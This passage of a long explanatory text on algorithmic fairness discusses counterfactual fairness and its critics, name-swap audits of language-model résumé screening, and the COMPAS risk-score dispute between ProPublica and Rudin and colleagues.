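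Kilbertus and colleagues call the result counterfactual unfairness. As in other sensitivity analyses, experts then have to judge whether the value of p at which the unfairness becomes unacceptable is plausible.

On the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as p went from 0 to about 0.1, then only gradually until p reached 0.9, where it rose faster again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit between model and data caused the first rise and numerical instability the last. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones.

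A simple calculation suggests why strong confounding added so little unfairness. Suppose that in Model A, belonging to a disadvantaged group lowers GPA by 2 units and directly lowers LSAT by 1, and each unit of GPA adds 1 to LSAT. The total effect on LSAT is a loss of 3. Suppose a hidden cause explains half of the link between GPA and LSAT. To fit the same data, Model B must give each unit of GPA an effect of 0.5 and group membership a direct effect of −2, so the total loss is again 3. Moving a student to the other group raises GPA by 2 and LSAT by 3 in both models, so with linear equations like these, a predictor that is counterfactually fair under Model A is also fair under Model B. Kilbertus and colleagues allowed nonlinear equations, for which the two models need not agree exactly.

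The experiment left out hidden causes that affect both race and scores. Both models treat the whole gap in scores between groups as an effect of race. If a hidden cause produced part of that gap, for example through where a family has lived for generations, changing a student's race alone would change the scores by less than either model predicts. The predictor could then be unfair even with linear equations.

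Two ordinary predictors, one that used race as an input and one that didn't, scored worse than the fair predictor at every value of p. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored these two differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's rather than by how much they would change if a student's race changed. An ordinary predictor could therefore score badly partly because it was more accurate.

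The same researchers then predicted the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from their satisfaction with their jobs, managers and organisation. Three features have three pairs of noise terms, so the researchers used an algorithm to search for the combination of correlations, each within a chosen limit, that caused the most unfairness. Setting every correlation to the limit is not always possible. For example, one variable can't have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other. Unfairness followed a similar curve, rising early, levelling off and then rising slightly at the end.

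### Approximate fairness under several models

When experts disagree about the causal model, a school might want predictions that are fair whichever expert is right. Russell, Kusner and colleagues point out in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that requiring exact fairness under many models may leave only predictors that give everyone the same prediction.

Requiring counterfactual fairness under just two models can force a predictor to give everyone the same prediction. Suppose race lowered a group's exam scores by 5 points in one model and by 6 in the other. Under the first model, a student from that group with a score of 30 must get the same prediction as a student from the other group with 35. Under the second, a student from the first group with 29 must also get that prediction. So students in the same group with scores of 29 and 30 get the same prediction. The same reasoning applies to every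 pair of neighbouring scores, so everyone gets the same prediction.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference ε between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions:

| f(x(A←a), a) − f(x(A←a′), a′) | ≤ ε.

If the model leaves some uncertainty about the counterfactual features, the condition has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, students with 29 and 30 could now get predictions up to 2ε apart. The training procedure minimises

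average prediction error + λ · Σ average of max(0, difference − ε), summed over the causal models.

The penalty applies only to differences larger than ε, and λ controls how much it counts.

Russell and colleagues applied this to Black and white students in the law school data, using the knowledge model and the residual model together. They chose the smallest λ for which the condition held for 95% of students under both models. Accuracy fell as they reduced ε, so a school has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They rejected the simpler method of averaging the predictions of separate fair models because the average could still be very unfair under one of the models.

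A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models, and asked where the list would come from. The law school example illustrates the problem, because both of its models assume that no hidden cause connects race with the scores. Using the two together gives no protection if that assumption is wrong.

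### When the records are wrong

A correct causal model would still leave errors in the data. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined three common problems and judged that the law school data have all of them:

- Grades are an imperfect measure of the performance a school cares about.
- The data cover students who were already at law school, but a school would use the model on all its applicants.
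- Schools' own policies affect how well students do.

For each problem, they drew a causal graph, set a limit on the problem's size, and calculated the widest range of values a fairness measure could then take. They did this for 14 datasets, with 18 prediction models for each. The measures below compare rates between groups, where "success" means the outcome the model predicts.

| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Sensitivity to data problems |
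|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Favourable predictions among everyone | Lowest |
| False positive rate parity | Favourable predictions among people who did not succeed | Moderate |
| False negative rate parity | Unfavourable predictions among people who succeeded | Moderate on average, but among the highest on the law school data |
| Equalised odds | Both of the error rates above | Higher than for either rate, because it uses the larger gap |
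| Positive predictive parity | Success among people with favourable predictions | Highest on several datasets, including census incomes |
| Negative predictive parity | Success among people with unfavourable predictions | Among the highest on the law school data |

Demographic parity does not use outcomes, so wrongly recorded outcomes do not affect it. They affect the two predictive measures most. Suppose up to 50 outcomes are wrong in a dataset of 1,000 people, and the model made favourable predictions for 50 members of a minority, 40 of whom are recorded as having succeeded. If all the errors could be among those 50 people, their true success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

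Problems can also combine. When Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of outcomes in census data to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the largest possible gap in equalised odds reached the maximum the measure can take. For the two error rates, the combined effect of wrong outcomes and missing people was roughly the sum of the separate effects, while for the predictive measures it was smaller. These are worst cases, and an auditor who knows how the errors arose can narrow the range.

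Causal measures are also affected when people are missing from the data. In one experiment, the possible error in counterfactual fairness grew in proportion to the share of the population that was missing. Fawkes and colleagues warn that whether someone is in a dataset nearly always depends on the protected attribute, which can make the dataset's causal graph wrong. Suppose knowledge is unrelated to race among young people in general, but one racial group needs more of it to get into law school. Among law students, that group will know more on average, which contradicts the knowledge model.

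### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity needs no causal graph and withstands bad data well, but researchers often dismiss it as crude. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness, which relies on a causal model, is "basically equivalent" to it. They argue in five steps that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

1. No variable in the causal model affects the unmeasured influences U.
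2. No variable affects the protected attribute A either. The definition of counterfactual fairness does not require this, but Rosenblatt and Witter know of no causal model in this literature that breaks the rule.
3. U and A are therefore independent.
4. A counterfactually fair predictor uses U, and setting A to a different value does not change the distribution of anyone's prediction.
5. Predictions therefore have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

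For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define each person's unmeasured influence u as that predictor's output, and a new predictor that returns u. Demographic parity makes u independent of A. In this model, changing A does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

If they are right, a school could skip the causal model and adjust an ordinary prediction ȳ with

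ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the predictions, and μₐ and σₐ are those of the student's group. On the law school data, this met demographic parity with an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for their version of the knowledge model. It also kept students within each group in the order of the ordinary predictions, while the knowledge model changed that order drastically.

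Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts the first argument for simple graphs but not in general, because step 2 can fail. Suppose a predictor uses only the region where a student's grandparents lived. Changing the student's race would not change that region, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But regions differ in racial make-up, so average predictions differ between groups. Versions of counterfactual fairness that permit some causal paths and forbid others have no simple connection to demographic parity either. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also notes that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fairness between groups.

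The first argument matters in practice where step 2 holds. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same implication for Berkeley if there are no hidden common causes. Together, the six departments admitted a larger share of men than of women, so on that graph their decisions were not counterfactually fair, even if every committee treated men and women alike, because the standard counts the path through choice of department as well as the direct one.

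Silva rejects the converse altogether, with a counterexample in which each student has two possible test scores, X₀ as a member of group 0 and X₁ as a member of group 1. Both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Nothing affects which group a student belongs to. The predictor returns the student's actual score, which has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds for any ρ.

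A student in group 0 who scored 2 would have scored 2ρ on average in group 1, with a variance of 1 − ρ². The prediction is counterfactually fair if ρ is 1, because the score would still have been 2, but not if ρ is 0.5, because the score would have averaged 1. As in the coin-flip example, no experiment can measure ρ, because we never see both scores for one student.

This shows the mistake in the converse argument. Rosenblatt and Witter can call a prediction u an unmeasured influence, but calling it that doesn't ensure that a student would have had the same u in another group. They acknowledge that they can choose the causal model, and one can always choose a model in which a given predictor is fair, but an auditor needs to know whether the predictor is fair in the actual world.

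Silva is right about the logic, but the first argument still gives auditors a useful test. If nothing affects race or sex, a predictor whose results differ between groups can't be counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter's version of the residual model fails this test, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so at least one of that model's assumptions must be wrong. Passing the test would not show that a predictor is fair.

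The counterexample also shows that a school using the simple adjustment would have to believe that ρ = 1, meaning that a student who scores higher than 90% of their own group would also have scored higher than 90% of the other group if they had belonged to it. A school that accepts this doesn't need a knowledge variable. The residual model makes a similar assumption, because it gives students the same residuals whichever group they belong to.

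Silva expected the changes in order, because the methods use different information and first-year grades are hard to predict from these data. Silva also found that the order of the ordinary predictions poorly matched the order of students' actual grades. Keeping the order of the ordinary predictions is therefore a weak reason to prefer a method.

Silva raises a more practical concern about what happens after a fair prediction. A student who would have done well without discrimination may still face it at law school, and may fail there and lose time and money. A school could reject such students for their own protection, but Silva suggests that institutions should bear more of the risk, for instance by making it easy to transfer to a programme that suits the student better.

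## Résumé screening by language models: what changing a name shows

Employers have begun to sort job applications with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Researchers have tested many of these models by giving them the same résumé under different names and comparing the results. Students' test scores don't allow such a direct comparison, because nobody can see what the same student would have scored as a member of another racial group. The name test doesn't require a causal graph of the world, but its results are still hard to interpret, because names signal more than race and scholars disagree about what it would mean to change someone's race.

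### Giving out names at random

The design comes from experiments on human employers, which social scientists call correspondence experiments. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a 5, but less likely to get at least a 4. These differences don't show whether the model was biased, because the groups may have differed in experience. Gaebler and colleagues therefore made eight copies of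 each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, changing only the name, pronouns and other direct signs of race or sex.

In real applications, a person's family background affects both their name and their schooling, so it confounds the relationship between name and score. When the auditor assigns the name, nothing in the applicant's life affects it. This is the intervention do(name = x), and the difference in average scores between names is the effect of the name. The auditor doesn't have to measure any confounders or know how family background affects names and schooling.

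A program also allows a comparison that a human employer doesn't. It can judge both versions of one résumé with no memory of the first, so the auditor sees the actual result and the counterfactual one. (Many models add some randomness to their answers, in which case the auditor has to repeat each request.)

### What else a name signals

An auditor who calls the effect of a name an effect of race has to assume that the name signals race and little else. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that names also suggest education, income and citizenship. First names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest age as well. Using hundreds of names keeps a few odd ones from deciding the result, but it doesn't separate race from family income if the Black names as a group also suggest a poorer family.

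The model also has to recognise the race or sex that a name is meant to convey. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each candidate's race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues added club memberships and languages to the names, and their models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A test that appears to compare Black and white candidates may therefore compare candidates whose race the model recognises with candidates whose race it doesn't.

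Adding any name to a résumé can change a model's rating. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless version. With a name from any of three racial groups, one Gemini model rated a weak résumé lower than the nameless version, while a Claude model rated two strong résumés higher.

Other lines of a résumé signal race too. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. If an employer deletes names before the model reads the résumé, swapping names will have no effect, but the model can still respond to the university.

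### Four audits of one model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models with about 6,000 real American job adverts. For each advert they wrote four pairs of short candidate profiles that differed only in the name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. Pairs with matching answers don't affect the gap, so

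gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested on sex favoured women. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between generations of models, and suggest that developers caused this by changing how they correct a model's behaviour after its initial training.

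The racial gap can be small even when changing the name changes many decisions. With OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, the gap was only 0.16 points, but the decision changed in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, about equally often in each direction. Some of these changes may be due to the particular names rather than race. Swapping one white name for another would show how many, but Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

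The claimed reversal also depends on a single model from 2023, and other researchers got different results with GPT-3.5. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) began a study that eventually covered five models and about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly chosen qualifications. The results in the table come from the team's summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

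| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Output | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | White names favoured by 2.1 points | Men favoured by 1.9 points |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black women 0.38 above white men, Black men 0.30 below them | Women 0.45 higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher | Women higher |
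| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Differences between many of the six groups | Men 1.0% to 1.4% higher |

In the study by An and colleagues, race and sex have to be considered together. White women scored 0.22 points above white men, and the average for Black candidates of both sexes was only about 0.07 points below the average for white candidates. An audit that reported race alone would have missed the penalty for Black men. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, that penalty would lower a Black man's chance of an interview by 1.4 percentage points.

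A change between generations of models can't explain why audits of the same model disagree. The name "GPT-3.5" covers several versions, which may account for some of the differences. The audits also used different tasks. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of the profiles, so the gap they found reflects only which profiles were among the 9% rejected, whereas a score or a salary can differ for every profile. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the study by Gaebler and colleagues, also suggests that developers' corrections may have caused the preference for women and minorities, but says the cause is unclear.

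In an older study, University of Washington researchers found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time. This figure, which looks far more alarming than the results above, measures how often the models favoured those names, not by how much. The models were not prompted for hiring decisions. According to Keita and colleagues, they were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare.

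### When the test resembles real use

Karvonen and Marks found that a model can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. They instructed every model not to discriminate, and the gaps between groups were close to zero in simple tests. When they added Meta's name, location and published description of its culture, the gap for one Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasons before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

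Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they removed it. The models' written reasons also failed to explain the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasons never mentioned either. An employer therefore has to test the exact instructions it plans to use, and retest them after any change.

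Some auditors show the model two résumés and ask which is better. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that such a test may measure a preference for whichever résumé comes first. Showing every pair in both orders would reveal that preference.

### The words around the name

The study by Keita and colleagues seems to contradict most of the others on sex, but its male and female résumés differed in more than the name. They gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions for two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Because people tend to describe men and women differently, the researchers used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. The models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

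They separated the two influences by combining each type of name with each type of wording in 300 of the résumés. The table gives the effects on the salary estimate when the instructions described an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
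| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

The wording accounts for the whole gap in GPT-4o-mini's results, so this finding does not really conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, who changed only names and found that the model favoured women. DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile. A male name raised its salary estimates in this study but lowered the chance of an interview by 2.1 points in Gao and colleagues' study. The same system could do both, selecting more women for interviews but suggesting lower pay for them.

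Whether the effect of wording counts as discrimination again depends on the causal graph. If women describe themselves differently because of what others expect of them, wording is a mediator between sex and salary, as choice of department was between sex and admission at Berkeley. The experiment measures how the model responds to the wording, but it can't determine whether an employer should be allowed to reward it.

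### A direct effect with no route

A name swap deliberately breaks the link between sex and qualifications, so it can't show how much of a gap among real applicants comes from each. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure this with a causal graph. They generated 60,884 résumés in which names, education, experience and home states follow American population statistics. They used the graph to divide the effect of sex on a model's score into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications, and an effect through name and address.

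For accountants, one Gemini model scored men 1.1 points higher than women on a 100-point scale. Yu and colleagues divide this gap into 2.0 points through qualifications, −6.2 points through name and address, and a direct effect of 5.3 points. They found direct effects in 49 of 80 tests of sex or race in which the résumé did not show the attribute. They conclude that the models infer the attribute from other lines of the résumé and discriminate based on it.

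The model may infer an applicant's sex from the name, but that would not explain a direct effect, because the graph already includes the path through the name. Sex can affect the model's output only through the lines of the résumé, so the true direct effect should be zero.

The likely cause is a simplification in the calculation. Yu and colleagues sort first names into mostly male, mostly female and neutral, and also group states and levels of education. But the model reads the actual name, and men and women within the neutral group still tend to have different names. The calculation can't attribute that difference to the name category, so it counts the difference as a direct effect. Positivity is also a problem, because few men have mostly female names. If the 5.3 and the −6.2 are both effects of names, they nearly cancel and leave a preference of about one point for women's names. Swapping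 the names on the same résumés would test this.

### A screening tool that never saw a name

In June 2026, Dunham reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* on a Stanford study of 4 million job applications, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). A company called pymetrics asked applicants to play online games and recommended those who played like an employer's current staff. The study involved no language models or résumés, and pymetrics' models were not given names, so swapping names would have revealed nothing.

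American guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that a model could favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. The Berkeley case was the reverse, with an overall gap that largely disappeared when Bickel and his colleagues looked at each department.

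Dunham writes that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions that failed the test, but in the study 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions. The share of Black applicants who sent at least one such application was 31%. The study compares whoever applied, and only 40% of applicants stated their race. It shows that outcomes differed, but not whether the cause was the choice of games, the staff used as examples for the models, or differences between the applicants.

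### Which Greg is the white Jamal?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that the common description of a name swap as a comparison between a Black applicant and an otherwise identical white one is based on a mistake about race.

A causal graph typically shows race as a cause, with a person's school, neighbourhood and name among its effects. Intervening on race then requires modularity, meaning that the equations for everything else stay the same. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu object that being Black in America partly consists of occupying a certain position in society, which includes where people live and study. On their view, such features are "constitutive" of race, rather than effects of a physical trait. Similarly, having three sides is part of what makes a shape a triangle, so changing the number of sides means it is no longer a triangle. Bynum and colleagues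 note that census categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace are often used to define one another, so it is hard to change one and hold the others fixed.

The statistics blogger Jessica quotes an example from Hu in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard…*. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which Hu describes as mostly Black. An auditor wants to know whether an employer would have called him back if he were white. Hu offers three possible versions of a white Jamal.

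| Student | School | Grade average | What changes along with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | 3.7 | Nothing |
| Greg1 | Pomona | 3.9 | Grades, by the racial gap at Pomona |
| Greg2 | Diamond Ranch, described as mostly white | 3.82 | The school, and grades by the national racial gap |

Suppose a screening model interviews every applicant with an average above 3.8. It rejects both Jamal and the first Greg, so swapping the name reveals no discrimination. But it interviews Greg1 and Greg2. Whether the audit finds discrimination therefore depends on which Greg the auditor compares with Jamal, and swapping the name always produces the first.

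Someone who trusts causal graphs can answer part of this. Comparing Jamal with the first Greg measures a direct effect, while the other two comparisons include effects through schooling, so the auditor has to decide which paths the employer is responsible for. The auditor also needs accurate facts about those paths. A reader of Jessica's post looked up both schools and found that they are mostly Hispanic. But none of this answers the constitutive objection. If school and neighbourhood are part of what Jamal's race is, better data can't show who the white Jamal would be, because there is no fact about that.

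### Changing what the reader perceives

One reply is that a résumé experiment changes what the reader believes about the applicant's race, not the race itself. In the discussion below Jessica's post, one commenter argues that when an employer sees only a résumé, the name is in effect the applicant's race. The experiment doesn't need a coherent idea of race, because an employer can discriminate on a confused one.

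This reply protects the basic result. In the test by Gao and colleagues, changing the names moved GPT-3.5's acceptance rate by 2.1 points, whichever theory of race is correct. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another name-swapping study, makes only this kind of claim and uses racial labels as shorthand for the signals sent by names.

To say that the model responded to perceived race is a further step, and Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence for it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Using a separate set of examples, they found a direction u along which the activations for Black and white candidates differed. They then moved each activation v to the neutral midpoint b along that direction:

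v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. This change, together with a similar one for sex, reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test. It also reduced the gaps between candidates from different universities, although the researchers had not used universities to find the direction. Names and universities therefore seem to affect decisions partly through something they share inside the model. That could be race, but it could also include social class, since names and universities signal both.

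The reply is weaker against rules that never mention race. Another commenter imagines an employer who bans high-volume hairstyles for everyone. Black and white employees with the same hair get the same treatment, but the rule burdens Black employees more. The equivalent in résumé screening would be a model that marks down everyone from Pomona. Jamal and the first Greg would get the same low score, so changing the name would not expose the rule.

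### Changing one aspect at a time

Another reply is that although nobody can change race as a whole, single aspects of it can be changed. An auditor can replace "Georgetown" with "Howard" on a résumé, and the meaning of that intervention is clear. Keita and colleagues changed names and wording, and Karvonen and Marks changed universities. Changing the university also catches some effects that a name swap misses, such as a penalty for attending Pomona.

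However, the separate effects don't necessarily add up to an effect of race. A Black-sounding name might change a model's output for a Howard University graduate but not for a Georgetown graduate. An aspect can also signal things other than race, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a university may indicate prestige, region and academic focus.

The auditor must also decide which aspects to test. The experiment measures the size of the effect of "Howard", but calling that effect racial depends on knowing what Howard University is and who has studied there. These are the social facts that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu emphasise.

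### Leaving Jamal as he is

Bynum and colleagues use what philosophers call backtracking counterfactuals instead of changing race. They keep every equation in the structural causal model, including the one for race, and work out what different starting conditions would have led to a different result. These conditions are the model's unmeasured terms, and the analyst specifies which of them could have been different and how likely each alternative is.

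Their hiring example shows how this measures unfairness. Qualifications follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer accepts every majority applicant but accepts minority applicants only if their qualifications are above 0. Suppose each applicant could have had any level of qualifications found in the population. The levels at which a minority applicant would be hired average 0.8, while those at which a majority applicant would be hired average 0. The employer therefore demands 0.8 standard deviations more from the minority applicant on average.

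To audit a screening model, the auditor could keep Jamal's name and school the same and raise his grades until the model accepts him, then do the same for Greg. If Jamal needs a 3.9 and Greg a 3.7, the model's threshold is 0.2 higher for Jamal. This comparison doesn't require the claim that Greg is who Jamal would have been, so Hu's question does not arise.

But the auditor can't easily attribute the difference to race. If Jamal and Greg went to different schools, the model may be responding to the school. If their résumés match except for the name, the auditor has done another name swap, measured in grades instead of callbacks. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a qualification. Bynum and colleagues ask whether such a measure captures only "morally relevant qualifications" or also people's access to resources. Jamal's 3.7 could reflect both his ability and what his school was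 able to offer him.

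## COMPAS: did the risk score depend on race?

COMPAS is a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret, so nobody outside the company that sells it could audit it as researchers audit a language model, by changing a name and running it again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. In 2020 Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that the records do not support this conclusion, because ProPublica had made a faulty assumption about age.

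### From questionnaire to score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker was called Northpointe in 2016 and now trades as equivant. The questionnaire has 137 items, including questions about past offences, drug use and how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Most of the items are there to identify people's needs. The risk assessment has only six inputs, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), but an input can be a scale that combines several items. Race is not an item, according to equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*.

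The software produces a raw score and converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. One score is for crime in general and another is for violent crime. The company's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as

−w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocation and education + w₅ · history of noncompliance.

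The guide does not give the weights.

### ProPublica's regression

For the general score, ProPublica analysed 6,172 people whom the county had scored before trial. It used logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of an outcome, here a medium or high score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives these weights, apart from those for other racial groups:

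log odds = −1.526 + 0.477 (Black) + 0.269 × prior offences + 1.308 (under 25) − 1.356 (over 45) + 0.221 (female) − 0.311 (misdemeanour charge) + 0.686 (new arrest within two years).

For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend within two years, the equation predicts a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a Black man with the same characteristics, it predicts a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. The same calculation for the violence score gives 9.6% and 17.0%, a difference of 77%.

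ProPublica reported these percentages as if they applied to defendants generally. But for two men with five prior offences, the general equation gives the white man a 45% chance of a higher score and the Black man 57%, so the Black man is only 26% more likely to get one. Northpointe objected in 2016 that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted its risk ratios, and the objection about interpretation has some merit. The gap remains, however, because the equation's weight for Black defendants is well above zero.

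ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offences, age and sex. This causal claim would be correct if the regression had adjusted, in the right form, for everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups.

### The argument over error rates

Most of the public argument was about a different calculation, the score's error rates by race. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

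Northpointe replied that ProPublica had ignored the difference in how often the two groups reoffended. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the score meant much the same for both groups. When the groups' rates of new arrests differ, an imperfect score generally can't give equal error rates and also mean the same for both groups.

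*The COMPAS case* (Rodà, 2025) illustrates the problem with two groups of 100 people. In each group, a program marks 20 people as high risk and is wrong about five. If 80 people in one group and 60 in the other do not reoffend, the false positive rates are 5/80 and 5/60, or 6.3% and 8.3%. So the gap in error rates doesn't by itself show that a program treats the groups differently. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* (2016) had already argued that the regression still found a racial gap after adjusting for reoffending, so ProPublica's case rested heavily on it.

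### Reading age off the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of the formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They assumed that the raw score is a sum of terms, one for each input, and that only the two age terms can be negative. Under these assumptions, an arrest record or a drug problem can raise the score but not lower it.

People aged 30 have different scores because their records and answers differ, but the lowest possible score at that age belongs to someone who was first arrested at 30 and whose other terms are all zero. If the data include such a person at nearly every age, plotting the lowest score at each age shows how age contributes to the score. This doesn't require knowing how the program weighs anything else.

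Rudin and colleagues found that those lowest scores lie on a line with two bends, not on the straight line that the guide's formula, taken literally, would produce. Each extra year of age lowers the raw general score by 0.056 up to about 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 a year up to about 22 and by only 0.026 a year after 48. They fitted the general line to 100 people whose first arrest was at their current age and whose known records added nothing to the score, after removing a few people whose recorded ages seemed wrong.

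ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands, which treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the Black defendants in this band were 30, all the white defendants were 40, and their records and answers were identical. A program that used the reconstructed age term and never used race would give the Black defendants raw scores 0.42 higher. A regression that used the age band instead of exact age would attribute the whole difference to race.

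In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) said that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. The final version corrects this to the three age bands that ProPublica used. The objection still holds, because an effect of age can be mistaken for an effect of race whenever the regression models age with the wrong shape and the racial groups differ in age.

### How much of the racial gap is left

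Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and also found a large weight for race. They then subtracted their age term from every raw score and trained four types of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an input. The table gives the typical size of the models' errors.

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
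|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Including race reduced the models' errors by only 2% to 3%. For every model that used race, another did almost as well without it. Rudin and colleagues therefore hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

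However, a racial gap in scores can matter to defendants even if adding race to a model makes it only slightly more accurate. In the linear model of the general score, adding race lowers the mean squared error by 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125. If half the defendants were Black and half white, and race were unrelated to the other inputs, leaving out a constant gap g between the two groups would add g²/4 to the mean squared error. The gap would then be about 0.22, the same difference that being four years younger makes for a defendant under 33. Since race is related to criminal history, the gap could be larger.

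A more direct test would be to add the reconstructed age term to ProPublica's regression and see how far the race coefficient of 0.477 falls. Rudin and colleagues say that a correct age term could reduce the problem, but they base their argument on the prediction errors. Their work shows that ProPublica's inference was unsafe, but not how much of the gap age explains.

### The answers nobody outside had

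Rudin and colleagues also lacked some of the information the reconstruction depends on. They added probation records to ProPublica's data, but many of the questionnaire answers were not public.

| Scale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
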